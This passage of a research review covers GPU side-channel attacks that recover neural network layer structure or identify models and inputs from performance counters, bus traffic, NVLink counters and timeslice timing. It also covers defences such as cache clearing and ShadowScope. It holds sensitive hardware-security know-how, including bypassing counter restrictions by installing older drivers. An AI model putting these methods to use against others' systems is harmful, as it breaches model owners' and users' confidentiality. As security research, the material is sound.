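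The survey's table of defences lists two that could work against leaks through context switches. One is hardware whose activity looks the same whatever it computes, which requires a larger and slower chip. The other is to add dummy operations to the victim's work, which needs no new hardware but adds a lot of computing time.

Dummy operations offer limited protection for a training run. If the victim inserts them at random places in each iteration, a majority vote across iterations removes most of them. If they stay in the same places, the vote keeps them and the attacker recovers a network with extra layers, but only if the dummies look like real layers. A pooling operation that does not change the size of the next layer's input, for example, would be easy to identify.

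Clearing the L2 cache at every context switch would address the source of the signal more directly. The spy would then find none of its data in the cache, whichever layer the victim had run, so its misses would always be the same. All programs would have to reload their data at the start of every turn, but at the K40's maximum memory speed of 288 GB per second, filling its whole 1.5 MB cache takes about 5 microseconds. This delay would be small if turns last milliseconds, although newer GPUs have much larger caches and would need more time. Clearing the cache would not remove other delays, such as the time the GPU takes to save the victim's unfinished kernel.

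## 2019 to 2023: Decoding profiles of the victim's own kernels

Wei and colleagues' spy inferred the victim's layers from disturbances in the spy's own kernels. Three other studies started from measurements of the victim's kernels, such as how long each one ran and how much memory it read, which give an attacker much more information about each layer. When the nine-layer network processes one image, a profile of its kernels shows that layer 2 reads 64 KB and writes 64 KB. The spy in the earlier cache example would count zero misses for eight of the nine layers, including layer 2.

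An ordinary user can't take these measurements, because CUPTI gives a program counts only from its own context. The attackers in the three studies therefore need physical access to the machine or administrator rights on it.

### Measurements from outside the GPU

In March 2020, three months before *Leaky DNN*, *DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues) described an attack on devices that contain a GPU, such as the computer in a self-driving car. The attacker has one such device and wants the structure of its network in order to attack every other device that runs the same network.

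The attacker taps both the memory bus between the GPU and its main memory and the PCIe link between the GPU and the CPU. Hu and colleagues assume that the attacker can see which addresses the GPU reads and writes but not the data, so encrypting the data would not help. In a weaker version, the attacker picks up the device's electromagnetic radiation, which reveals how much data moves but not the addresses.

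The attacker then calculates five features for each of the victim's kernels:

| Feature | How the attacker would get it |
|---|---|
| Duration | time between the launch and completion messages on the PCIe link |
| Read volume | data the GPU reads from main memory while the kernel runs |
| Write volume | data the GPU writes to main memory while the kernel runs |
| Input-to-output ratio | the previous kernel's write volume divided by this kernel's |
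| Dependency distance | how far back in the sequence the attacker finds the earliest kernel whose output this one reads (needs the addresses) |

Hu and colleagues ran networks on a Tesla K40 and used the GPU's performance counters to emulate tapping connections, without physically tapping any. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019), an earlier preprint, names the tool as nvprof, NVIDIA's command-line profiler. The results therefore show how well the method decodes clean measurements. Applying them to an attacker with probes assumes that the attacker could get measurements nearly as good.

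### From kernels to layers

Even a complete list of kernels doesn't show where one layer ends and the next begins. While a program runs, NVIDIA's neural network library chooses among seven ways to compute a convolution, and one convolutional layer can turn into more than ten kernels. According to Hu and colleagues, a typical network has between 65 and 1,500 kernels in total. Many of these kernels look alike. When the researchers classified each kernel by its own features alone, they got about 30% wrong on average, and more than half wrong for the most complex networks.

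Speech recognition has the same difficulty. A recording consists of many short slices, each letter or speech sound covers several slices, and nobody has marked the boundaries. Graves, Fernández and colleagues (2006) solved this in *Connectionist Temporal Classification* with a method (CTC) that trains a network on whole sequences without marked boundaries. Hu and colleagues combined CTC with an LSTM, the type of network that Wei and colleagues also used.

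For each kernel, the LSTM gives a probability to every type of layer and to an extra label, the blank, which means "no new layer here". A path is one choice of label for every kernel. To turn a path into a sequence of layers, CTC merges neighbouring labels that are the same and then removes the blanks, written here as dashes:

```
conv   conv   -      ReLU   ReLU    becomes   conv ReLU
conv   -      conv   ReLU   -       becomes   conv conv ReLU
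```

The blank in the lower path keeps the two convolutions apart. Without it, they would merge into one, as they could in the *Leaky DNN* attack when the spy missed the ReLU between them.

Many paths lead to the same sequence of layers, so CTC adds up their probabilities:

```
P(path | x)   = y_1(path_1) * y_2(path_2) * ... * y_T(path_T)
P(layers | x) = sum of P(path | x) over all paths that become these layers
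```

Here x stands for the features of all T kernels, and y_t(k) is the probability that the LSTM gives to label k at kernel t. Suppose a trace has three kernels with these probabilities:

| Label | Kernel 1 | Kernel 2 | Kernel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Blank | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Five paths become "convolution, ReLU":

```
conv   -      ReLU    0.6 x 0.5 x 0.7 = 0.210
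conv   conv   ReLU    0.6 x 0.4 x 0.7 = 0.168
-      conv   ReLU    0.3 x 0.4 x 0.7 = 0.084
conv   ReLU   ReLU    0.6 x 0.1 x 0.7 = 0.042
conv   ReLU   -       0.6 x 0.1 x 0.2 = 0.012
total                                   0.516
```

The sequence of layers is the same whether or not the second kernel belongs to the convolution, so the LSTM doesn't have to determine which is true. Training adjusts the LSTM to make the total for the true sequence as large as possible, so the attacker only has to supply the order of the layers in each training network, not a label for every kernel.

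Longer traces have too many paths to list. Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, puts the number at almost 10^40 for 50 labels and 100 inputs. But paths that have reached the same point in the sequence at the same input can share a running total, which makes the sum quick to compute. To decode a new trace, Hu and colleagues used beam search, which extends only the most probable partial sequences at each step.

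### How many layers the decoder got wrong

The researchers measured mistakes with the layer error rate, which they adapted from Graves and colleagues' measure for speech:

```
layer error rate = edit distance / number of layers in the true sequence
```

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the predicted sequence into the true one. If a prediction for the nine-layer network left out one ReLU, its error rate would be 1/9, or 0.11.

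Hu and colleagues generated 8,500 random networks, trained the LSTM on 80% of them and used the rest to check it. They then tested it on published networks. This is a good design, because the decoder could not score well by recognising a network from its training set.

The table gives the error rates from the final paper. The layer counts follow from the published designs and, for VGG19, include batch normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs. The last column is the error rate multiplied by the layer count. ResNets are image classifiers with shortcuts that carry a layer's output past several later layers to an extra layer that adds it back in.

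| Network | Layers | Layer error rate | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 18 | 0.020 | 0.4 |
| VGG19 | 58 | 0.017 | 1 |
| ResNet34 | 124 | 0.040 | 5 |
| ResNet101 | 344 | 0.067 | 23 |
| ResNet152 | 514 | 0.068 | 35 |
| NASNet | not counted | 0.144 | not counted |

These error rates are low, but an attacker would still get a flawed copy of a large network. Most of the mistakes seem to be minor. Hu and colleagues print a prediction for ResNet34 whose only errors are two extra ReLU layers, and they report that the decoder recognised the convolutional and fully connected layers correctly. However, two errors in 124 layers would be a rate of 0.016, so either the 0.040 is an average over several traces or the printed example is better than usual.

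The AlexNet figure of 0.020 is odd, because a single mistake in 18 layers would give 0.056. The preprint has no entry for AlexNet but gives 0.020 for VGG16, which would fit one mistake in the 49 layers of the version with batch normalisation. The final paper may therefore have labelled the VGG16 figure as AlexNet by mistake. The NASNet figure also differs between the two versions, from 0.132 in the preprint to 0.144 in the final paper.

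NASNet, which came from an automated search for good designs, has the most complicated connections of the six. It also often has two convolutions in a row, whereas the random training networks consisted of conventional blocks, such as a convolution followed by ReLU and pooling. The decoder may therefore have learned patterns of layer order that don't hold in NASNet.

Context clearly helped with complex networks. As the random networks grew more complex, the error rate of a classifier that considered one kernel at a time rose from 0.18 to 0.5, while the full decoder's rose only from 0.065 to 0.104. But the two were designed entirely differently, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from neighbouring measurements and how much from knowing which layers usually follow each other.

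The decoder also tolerated moderate noise. Its error rate was 0.08 with random errors of 5% in the features, and 0.16 with errors of 30%. Hu and colleagues conclude that fake memory traffic would be a weak defence against tapping. Hiding the addresses would work better, but the known methods can increase memory traffic tenfold.

### Connections and hyperparameters

Once the attacker knows the order of the layers, they look for connections between them. If a layer reads from an address that an earlier layer wrote to, its input probably includes that earlier layer's output. The attacker can find the shortcuts in a ResNet this way, but needs the addresses from the memory bus. With electromagnetic measurements alone, the attacker can recover only networks in which each layer feeds only the next.

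The hyperparameters are harder to recover. Hu and colleagues start from the ReLU layers, because more than 98% of their reads miss the cache and so appear on the memory bus. In the nine-layer network, layer 2 reads 64 KB, or 16,384 numbers. An attacker who knows that the images are 32×32 pixels and assumes that layer 1 keeps this size can divide 16,384 by 1,024 to find that layer 1 has 16 filters. This doesn't determine the filter size, since 3×3 filters with padding 1 and 5×5 filters with padding 2 both produce a 32×32 output.

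DeepSniffer estimated the amount of data entering and leaving most types of layer with up to 98% accuracy. It then assumed a stride of 1 and picked hyperparameters at random from the settings that fitted these estimates. That assumption is wrong for several layers of ResNet18, the network used in the full demonstration. DeepSniffer is therefore good evidence that an attacker can recover the types and order of layers, but much weaker evidence that they can recover the hyperparameters.

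### Whether an imperfect copy is useful

Hu and colleagues argue that exact hyperparameters matter less than the layer sequence, and they tested this with adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses which wrong answer. An attacker who can't look inside the victim network trains substitute networks, finds changes that fool them, and tries the altered images on the victim.

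The victim was ResNet18, and the test used 100 images from each of ten classes. Each attack combined four substitutes:

| Substitutes | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Four networks of mixed design | 14.6% |
| VGG networks | 18.1% |
| DenseNet networks | 25.5% |
| Other ResNets | 43% |
| Four reconstructions of ResNet18 | 75.9% |

The preprint and the final paper report the same figures, and both summarise them as a rise from 14.6–25.5% to 75.9%. None of the four reconstructions had exactly the right dimensions, so a close copy was enough.

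The comparison is less favourable to the side channel than it looks. An attacker who knew only that the victim was a ResNet would reach 43%. The "other ResNets" tested as substitutes were ResNet34, 50, 101 and 152, but not a plain ResNet18. An attacker who guessed that popular design might have done as well as one who used the side channel.

### Profiles without any order

*EZClone* (O’Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023) uses profiles that give only totals for a whole run, instead of the sequence of kernels. These totals show how often the program called each type of kernel and how long those calls took. The attacker, who could be a customer licensed to run the program on their own machine, can run the victim's executable under nvprof but cannot look inside it.

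The researchers point out that such a customer has the administrator rights that nvprof normally requires. They recorded their own profiles on a GPU that no other program was using.

The victims were the 36 image classifiers then in PyTorch's vision library, from nine families. O’Brien Weiss and colleagues recorded 50 profiles of each network on a Quadro RTX 8000, trained several models to identify the network from 38 of those profiles, and tested them on the other 12. A random forest identified every network correctly and needed only three measurements: the total time in a kernel that compares numbers, the average time per call of a batch normalisation kernel, and the total time in one of the convolution kernels.

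Because the training and test profiles in that test came from the same trained networks, the researchers repeated it with victims trained on different images, in ten classes instead of 1,000. The random forest still identified all 36. Naive Bayes dropped to 67% when it used 230 measurements but reached 100% with the best 25, probably because many of the others depended on the size of the last layer. Most of the classifiers needed only one training profile per network, so an attacker could prepare the whole list in under half an hour.

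The attack also worked on pruned networks, from which the owner has removed the least important weights to save computation. With half the weights removed, naive Bayes and the random forest still had no errors. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues expected this, because PyTorch multiplies by zero in place of the removed weights, so the GPU does the same work as before. Pruning whole filters would be a harder test, because it would change the size of the layers.

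Changing the GPU made a much larger difference. The table shows the percentage of networks that each classifier identified exactly and, in brackets, the percentage for which it got at least the family right.

| Classifier | Trained on RTX 8000, tested on Tesla T4 | Trained on Tesla T4, tested on RTX 8000 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 72.2 (97.2) | 75.0 (97.2) |
| Random forest | 41.7 (80.6) | 44.4 (58.3) |
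| Nearest neighbours | 36.1 (75.0) | 27.8 (50.0) |

The random forest was perfect on one GPU but got fewer than half right on another. The two machines also had different versions of CUDA, which may explain part of the drop. Random guessing would be right 2.8% of the time, so the profiles still carry a lot of information.

### Choosing from a list or rebuilding a network

EZClone chooses one of 36 known networks, while DeepSniffer tries to rebuild a network that may not be on any list, so these scores don't show that EZClone is the better attack.

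Choosing a network from a list takes far less information than working out its sequence of layers. Five or six well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of 36 networks. With the seven layer types that DeepSniffer distinguishes, there are 7^9, or about 40 million, possible sequences of nine layers, even before counting hyperparameters. The networks on a list also usually differ a lot. ResNet152 does several times as much work as ResNet18, so a rough measure of running time can tell them apart.

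If a classifier picks the right network, the attacker can look up its whole structure, as with Liu and colleagues' spy. But the classifiers can identify only networks on the list, and the attacker can't work out the order of layers in an unknown network from totals.

O'Brien Weiss and colleagues argue that a list is not much of a restriction, because companies have good reason to use the best published designs. That is probably true of many companies, but a structure taken from a published design is not much of a secret.

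### When memory changes what an attacker can measure

Both attacks assume that a kernel's duration mainly reflects the work it does. This is less true with unified memory, an NVIDIA feature that lets the CPU and GPU share one set of memory addresses. Data moves to the GPU in blocks called pages when a kernel first needs them. A request for a missing page is called a page fault, and the time the kernel spends waiting for the page adds to its duration.

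Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Arch-hints for Model Extraction*, compared eight measurements under these conditions on a Titan RTX. They scored each one by dividing its variation between layers by its variation between repeated runs. Reads from the GPU's main memory scored 2.6, kernel duration scored 17, and the amount of data moved to the GPU scored 437.

The movement of pages can also reveal a convolution's filter size, which DeepSniffer could not determine, because most of the data that moves is weights. In the nine-layer network, layer 4 has 18 KB of weights with 3×3 filters and 50 KB with 5×5 filters, although its output is the same size. An attacker who can measure the data moved could tell the two apart. If the weights then stay on the GPU, later images should cause no further movement, so the attacker would have to observe the network's first run.

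Wang and colleagues used an LSTM with CTC, as in DeepSniffer. It recovered about 50% of the layer sequence correctly from only the page-fault times or only the amount of data moved, and about 95% from five measurements, including L2 cache reads and writes. These measurements again came from performance counters, not from a tapped connection.

### What the decoder would need from a spy

DeepSniffer and the unified-memory study show that an LSTM can recover most of a network's layer sequence from clean measurements, even if that network was not in its training data. A spy with ordinary user rights would find it harder to get those measurements than to decode them.

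Hu and colleagues' noise test does not cover this problem. It changed the values for each kernel but left every kernel in the trace, whereas one of a spy's readings may cover several layers. CTC can merge several readings into one layer, but it can't output more layers than there are readings, so a spy would need at least 124 readings to recover all 124 layers of ResNet34 from a single pass through the network. If the victim completes that pass in five turns on the GPU, the spy can observe the effect on the cache at only about five points. Combining many passes might fill the gaps, but none of the three studies tried this.

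Two of the studies suggest that a spy could supply some of the measurements. Hu and colleagues mention the duration of the victim's kernels, and Wang and colleagues mention the victim's L2 cache traffic, with an accuracy of about 90%. Both cite *Rendered Insecure*, but the spy in that 2018 paper did not measure how long any single victim kernel ran or how much data it moved.

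## 2023 to 2026: Attacks after counter access was restricted

Since NVIDIA's 2019 restriction, a spy with ordinary user rights can read performance counters only if an administrator has allowed it or the driver is out of date. Some researchers kept using counters and assumed one of these conditions held. Others timed their own kernels instead, as Liu and colleagues had done in 2019.

### Counters on the links between GPUs

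Servers with several GPUs often connect them through NVLink. CUPTI normally gives a program only its own counts, but the NVLink counters are an exception. Zhang and colleagues based their NVBleed attack on these counters.

Zhang and colleagues examined 14 of these counters by running a spy that constantly copied data between two GPUs. At the same time, Blender, a 3D graphics program, rendered five frames and sent its own data over the same link. The counters labelled "user" showed only the spy's transfers, but those labelled "total" also showed five bursts of traffic from Blender. A spy can therefore count the victim's data directly instead of inferring it from contention, and it can run on a different GPU from the victim. The researchers selected the counters for total data received and total data transmitted, and used the received-data counter to identify programs.

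The 2019 restriction also covers these counters. Zhang and colleagues assume that the machine lacks NVIDIA's patch or that the attacker can get an older driver. Customers can usually install any driver they like in a rented virtual machine, and the victim's driver doesn't matter. According to Kim and colleagues, Wei and colleagues had already bypassed the patch for *Leaky DNN* by installing an older driver, with the spy and victim in separate virtual machines on one GPU.

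Downgrading the driver works only on older GPUs, because a 2018 driver doesn't support hardware released years later. But customers who are administrators inside their own virtual machines may not need to downgrade. Both of Zhang and colleagues' test machines had drivers newer than the patched versions, so the researchers presumably had administrator rights or had lifted the restriction themselves.

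### Recognising programs from link traffic

The two machines were a DGX-1 server with eight Tesla P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud machine with eight Tesla V100s. The victim ran one of 18 programs on two, four or eight GPUs. Eight of the programs ran molecular simulations, and the other ten trained neural networks, from a simple regression model to ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues recorded 50 traces per program and kept a fifth of them, 180 in total, for testing.

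The spy also timed its own transfers over the link, which slow down when the victim is using the link. The table compares the best F-measures, in percent, for timing alone and for timing combined with counters.

| GPUs the victim used | DGX-1, timing | DGX-1, both | Google Cloud, timing | Google Cloud, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.7 | 92.2 | 96.8 | 97.8 |
| 4 | 88.0 | 95.4 | 89.2 | 88.6 |
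| 8 | 82.3 | 90.9 | 73.4 | 85.4 |

Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. The counters helped most where timing was weakest, on the cloud machine with eight GPUs. With two GPUs on the same machine, they raised the number of correct answers only from 174 to 176 out of 180, and with four they didn't help at all.

One reason may be that CUPTI is slow. When Zhang and colleagues built covert channels over NVLink, the one that used timing reached 70.6 kilobits per second, while the one that used counters reached only 1.9 and had more errors.

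The scores cover all 18 programs together, so they don't show how well the spy distinguished the ten networks from one another. The spy also did not recover any network's layers, and Zhang and colleagues leave recovering hyperparameters to future work.

Link traffic may also be a poor source for recovering layer structure. The victims trained with data parallelism, in which each GPU holds a full copy of the network, processes part of every batch and exchanges results with the others. So the amount of traffic probably depends mostly on the number of weights. In the nine-layer network, layer 7 has 98% of the weights, so a spy that knew only the total would learn almost nothing about the two convolutional layers.

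In another experiment, the researchers rented a whole four-GPU cloud machine and split it into two virtual machines with two GPUs each. A spy in one of them identified which of 50 cartoon characters Blender was rendering in the other, with an F-measure of 88.6%. The spy's counters changed with the victim's traffic even though that traffic never crossed the link between the two pairs of GPUs. The researchers did not show that a cloud provider would put two customers on linked GPUs, and they did not repeat the experiment with neural networks.

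### Slower counters and hidden clocks

Zhang and colleagues used the 50 characters to test Naghibijouybari and colleagues' proposal to limit how often a program may read the counters. With one reading per second, the spy's F-measure was still above 40%, compared with 2% for random guessing.

Even if the counters are blocked entirely, an attacker can still use timing. When the spy and victim shared a virtual machine, timing alone gave an F-measure of 86.9% on the characters, and adding the counters raised it only to 91.6%. Zhang and colleagues also consider restricting access to precise clocks, but many harmless programs need them, and an attacker can build a substitute. Another option is to monitor for programs that constantly probe a link. They note that an existing system for detecting contention and dividing up a GPU's resources works only on single GPUs.

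### Other attacks that use counters

Few other studies from 2024 to 2026 use counters to learn about a model. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses them on mixture-of-experts language models. Some layers of these models contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and each token (a word or part of a word) goes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, has 64 experts in such a layer and uses six per token.

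In a mixture-of-experts model, the text determines how many tokens each expert handles. The experts run one after another, so an attacker with access to the counters can estimate these numbers and infer what the user wrote. The attack threatens users' privacy, but it requires knowing the model beforehand and doesn't reveal the structure of an unknown network.

No published attack appears to recover a network's layers from the counters of an AMD or Intel GPU. Zhang and colleagues mention an attack that used counters on mobile GPUs, but it targeted login details. The *BarraCUDA* attack recovered the weights of real networks on NVIDIA's small Jetson computers, something no attack using counters has done. It measured the GPU's electromagnetic emissions, so the attacker has to get close to the device.

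### Timing the victim's turns

Kim and colleagues used neither counters nor contention. Their attack, TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, measures how long each of the victim's turns on the GPU lasts.

They first had to find the maximum length of a turn. On an RTX 3080, they ran an empty loop of adjustable length next to another program and timed it. Loops of up to 2.0 milliseconds took no longer than they did alone. At 2.1 milliseconds, the measured time jumped by about 2 milliseconds, because the loop no longer fit in one turn and had to wait while the other program ran. The other two GPUs in the study had the same limit.

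The spy in the attack repeatedly runs a loop that takes 2.5 milliseconds. This is slightly too long for one turn, so one of the victim's turns falls in the middle:

```
spy      | 2.1 ms |              | 0.4 ms |
victim            | up to 2.1 ms |

measured time = 2.5 ms + victim's turn + about 0.2 ms of overhead
```

The spy measures about 4.8 milliseconds when the victim uses its full turn. If the victim has only 0.5 milliseconds of work ready, its turn ends early and the spy measures about 3.2 milliseconds.

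Turns that end early could help a spy find the boundaries between layers, but training software often sends many kernels to the GPU in advance, so the victim uses its whole turn. Kim and colleagues report that most measurements for the ResNet family were between 4.5 and 5.0 milliseconds, which suggests that most turns were full or nearly full. The spy learns from a full turn that the victim was busy, but not which layer was running.

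### Twenty known networks

The victim trained one of 20 image classifiers that come with a PyTorch example program: eight VGG networks, eight from the ResNet family and four versions of ShuffleNet. Kim and colleagues recorded the spy's measurements while each network trained on 4,000 images. They used these recordings to train an LSTM, which they then tested on new recordings.

The F-measure averaged 94.4% across three successive GPU generations (RTX 2080 Ti, RTX 3080 and RTX 4090). It was 94.0% when the victim trained on images that the attacker had not used. Some of the networks are very similar (VGG-11 and VGG-13 differ by only two convolutional layers), so this was a harder test than the five networks in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

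The LSTM only had to choose from a fixed list, so its 94.4% accuracy can't be compared directly with accuracy figures for layer recovery. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) later used the same kind of measurement to tell which of two known approval rules a language model was following.

Kim and colleagues also tested their attack on the RTX 4090 with one, two or three copies of a Rodinia program running beside the victim. The table gives F-measures in percent. The rows show how many copies ran while they recorded the training data, and the columns show how many ran during the attack.

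| Copies in training | 1 in attack | 2 in attack | 3 in attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.0 | 75.4 | 50.2 |
| 2 | 69.5 | 82.8 | 70.8 |
| 3 | 61.9 | 78.3 | 87.8 |

The average score is 73.7%, and even the worst, 50.2%, is about ten times what random guessing among 20 networks would give. Noise lowered the scores less than a change in noise between the two phases did. The average was 85.9% when both phases had the same number of copies and 67.7% when they didn't. An attacker could therefore train a classifier for each noise level and choose between them by checking how many programs are running, which ordinary users can do with NVIDIA's tools. This would be harder on a GPU where the other programs constantly changed.

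Restricting the counters has no effect on this attack. Kim and colleagues suggest defending against it by giving all programs turns of equal length, or by putting them in separate partitions with Multi-Instance GPU (MIG). They expect AMD and Intel GPUs to have the same weakness because programs also take turns on those GPUs, but they tested only NVIDIA GPUs.

### Spying from another GPU or partition

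In 2023 Dutta and colleagues showed that a spy program on one GPU of a DGX-1 could time its own reads to detect when a victim program displaced the spy's data from another GPU's L2 cache. The average number of cache misses rose from 5,653 when the victim's network had 64 hidden neurons to 10,197 when it had 512. Dutta and colleagues call this test preliminary and give no accuracy for it.

MIG partitions are not completely separate either. In *Behind Bars* (2026), Gu, Levine and colleagues reported that launching kernels in one partition of an H100 slightly delays certain memory reads in another. A spy could use these delays to identify which of 20 language models a victim was running, with an F-measure of 94.3%. They first noticed the effect in the performance counters, where a nearly idle kernel seemed to make about 43,000 requests to the L2 cache instead of 2,000. The extra requests came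 from the other partition's activity, which was therefore leaking directly into the counts, a possibility the 2018 experiments had left open.

### Using the counters for defence

*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses performance counters to check that a GPU program runs as expected. If an attacker makes the program skip a kernel or run different code, the counts usually change. The owner records reference traces under safe conditions and later compares new traces with them.

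The comparison has to start at the right place, which is also a problem for a spy. Almusaddar and colleagues solved it by inserting a small marker kernel before and after each of the program's own kernels, but a spy can't add markers to someone else's program. The markers perform an atomic operation that most programs rarely use, so a rise in the counter for that operation shows where a kernel begins or ends. In their trace of CifarNet, a small image classifier, the eight kernels are clearly separate.

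They tested four kinds of attack, the first two on a Tesla V100 and the others on a GeForce RTX 4060:

| Attack | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting the program to other code | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping or replacing a network's layers | 95% | 2% |
| Flipping bits in memory through rapid, repeated access (Rowhammer) | 100% | 4% |
| Slowing the program by disrupting its memory | 100% | 4% |

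In the last two cases, the attacker's program runs separately from the victim's, so ShadowScope presumably detects it through contention, the same way a spy detects a victim.

The 2% false alarm rate could be a nuisance, since a service that checked 1,000 runs a day would get about 20 false alarms. They were most common in programs with very short kernels, because CUPTI sometimes took fewer than 20 readings per kernel. For one sorting program, a quarter of the normal runs caused an alarm.

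This defence also needs the counter access that NVIDIA restricted, though with the newest Linux drivers an administrator could grant it only to the user running the monitoring program. Almusaddar and colleagues propose moving the check into the GPU, so that no software has to read the counters. They estimate this would slow programs by 4.6% on average.

### Transformers and models spread over several GPUs

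Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block contains fully connected layers and several attention heads, which relate the tokens to one another. An attacker would want to know the number of blocks and heads and the sizes of the layers.

No published attack appears to have recovered a transformer's layer structure from GPU performance counters, and the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* lists threats to transformers among its directions for future research. Ding and colleagues used counters on transformers whose structure they already knew. *Energon* (2025) comes closer. Its classifiers identified the number of layers and attention heads in several language models, but they used the GPU's power and temperature readings, not its performance counters.

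A transformer repeats the same kind of block, so a spy might decode one block and then count how often it recurs. But the kernels are short. Gu and colleagues counted about 19,000 kernel launches while GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, answered a prompt. The answer took at most three seconds, so the launches were less than 0.16 milliseconds apart on average. If the victim's turns lasted 2.1 milliseconds, as on Kim and colleagues' GPUs, a full turn would cover 13 or more kernels, and a spy that ran between turns would see only their combined effect.

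There is equally little evidence about models too large for one GPU. The victim networks in Zhang and colleagues' study ran on up to eight GPUs, but each GPU held a complete copy of the network. Owners of larger models have to split them across GPUs, for example by putting the first layers on one and the rest on another.

The link counters might reveal more about a model split across GPUs, because the GPUs would send each other the outputs of individual layers. If the owner split the nine-layer network after layer 3, the link would carry 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 numbers per image, or 16 KB. Zhang and colleagues found that NVLink sends data in steps of 32 bytes, so a spy that knew the batch size could measure the size of this output almost exactly, as long as nothing else used the link. Nobody seems to have tried this. Zhang and colleagues tested no GPU newer than the V100, and they left the later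 version of NVLink in A100 servers, and the switches that connect those GPUs, to future work.
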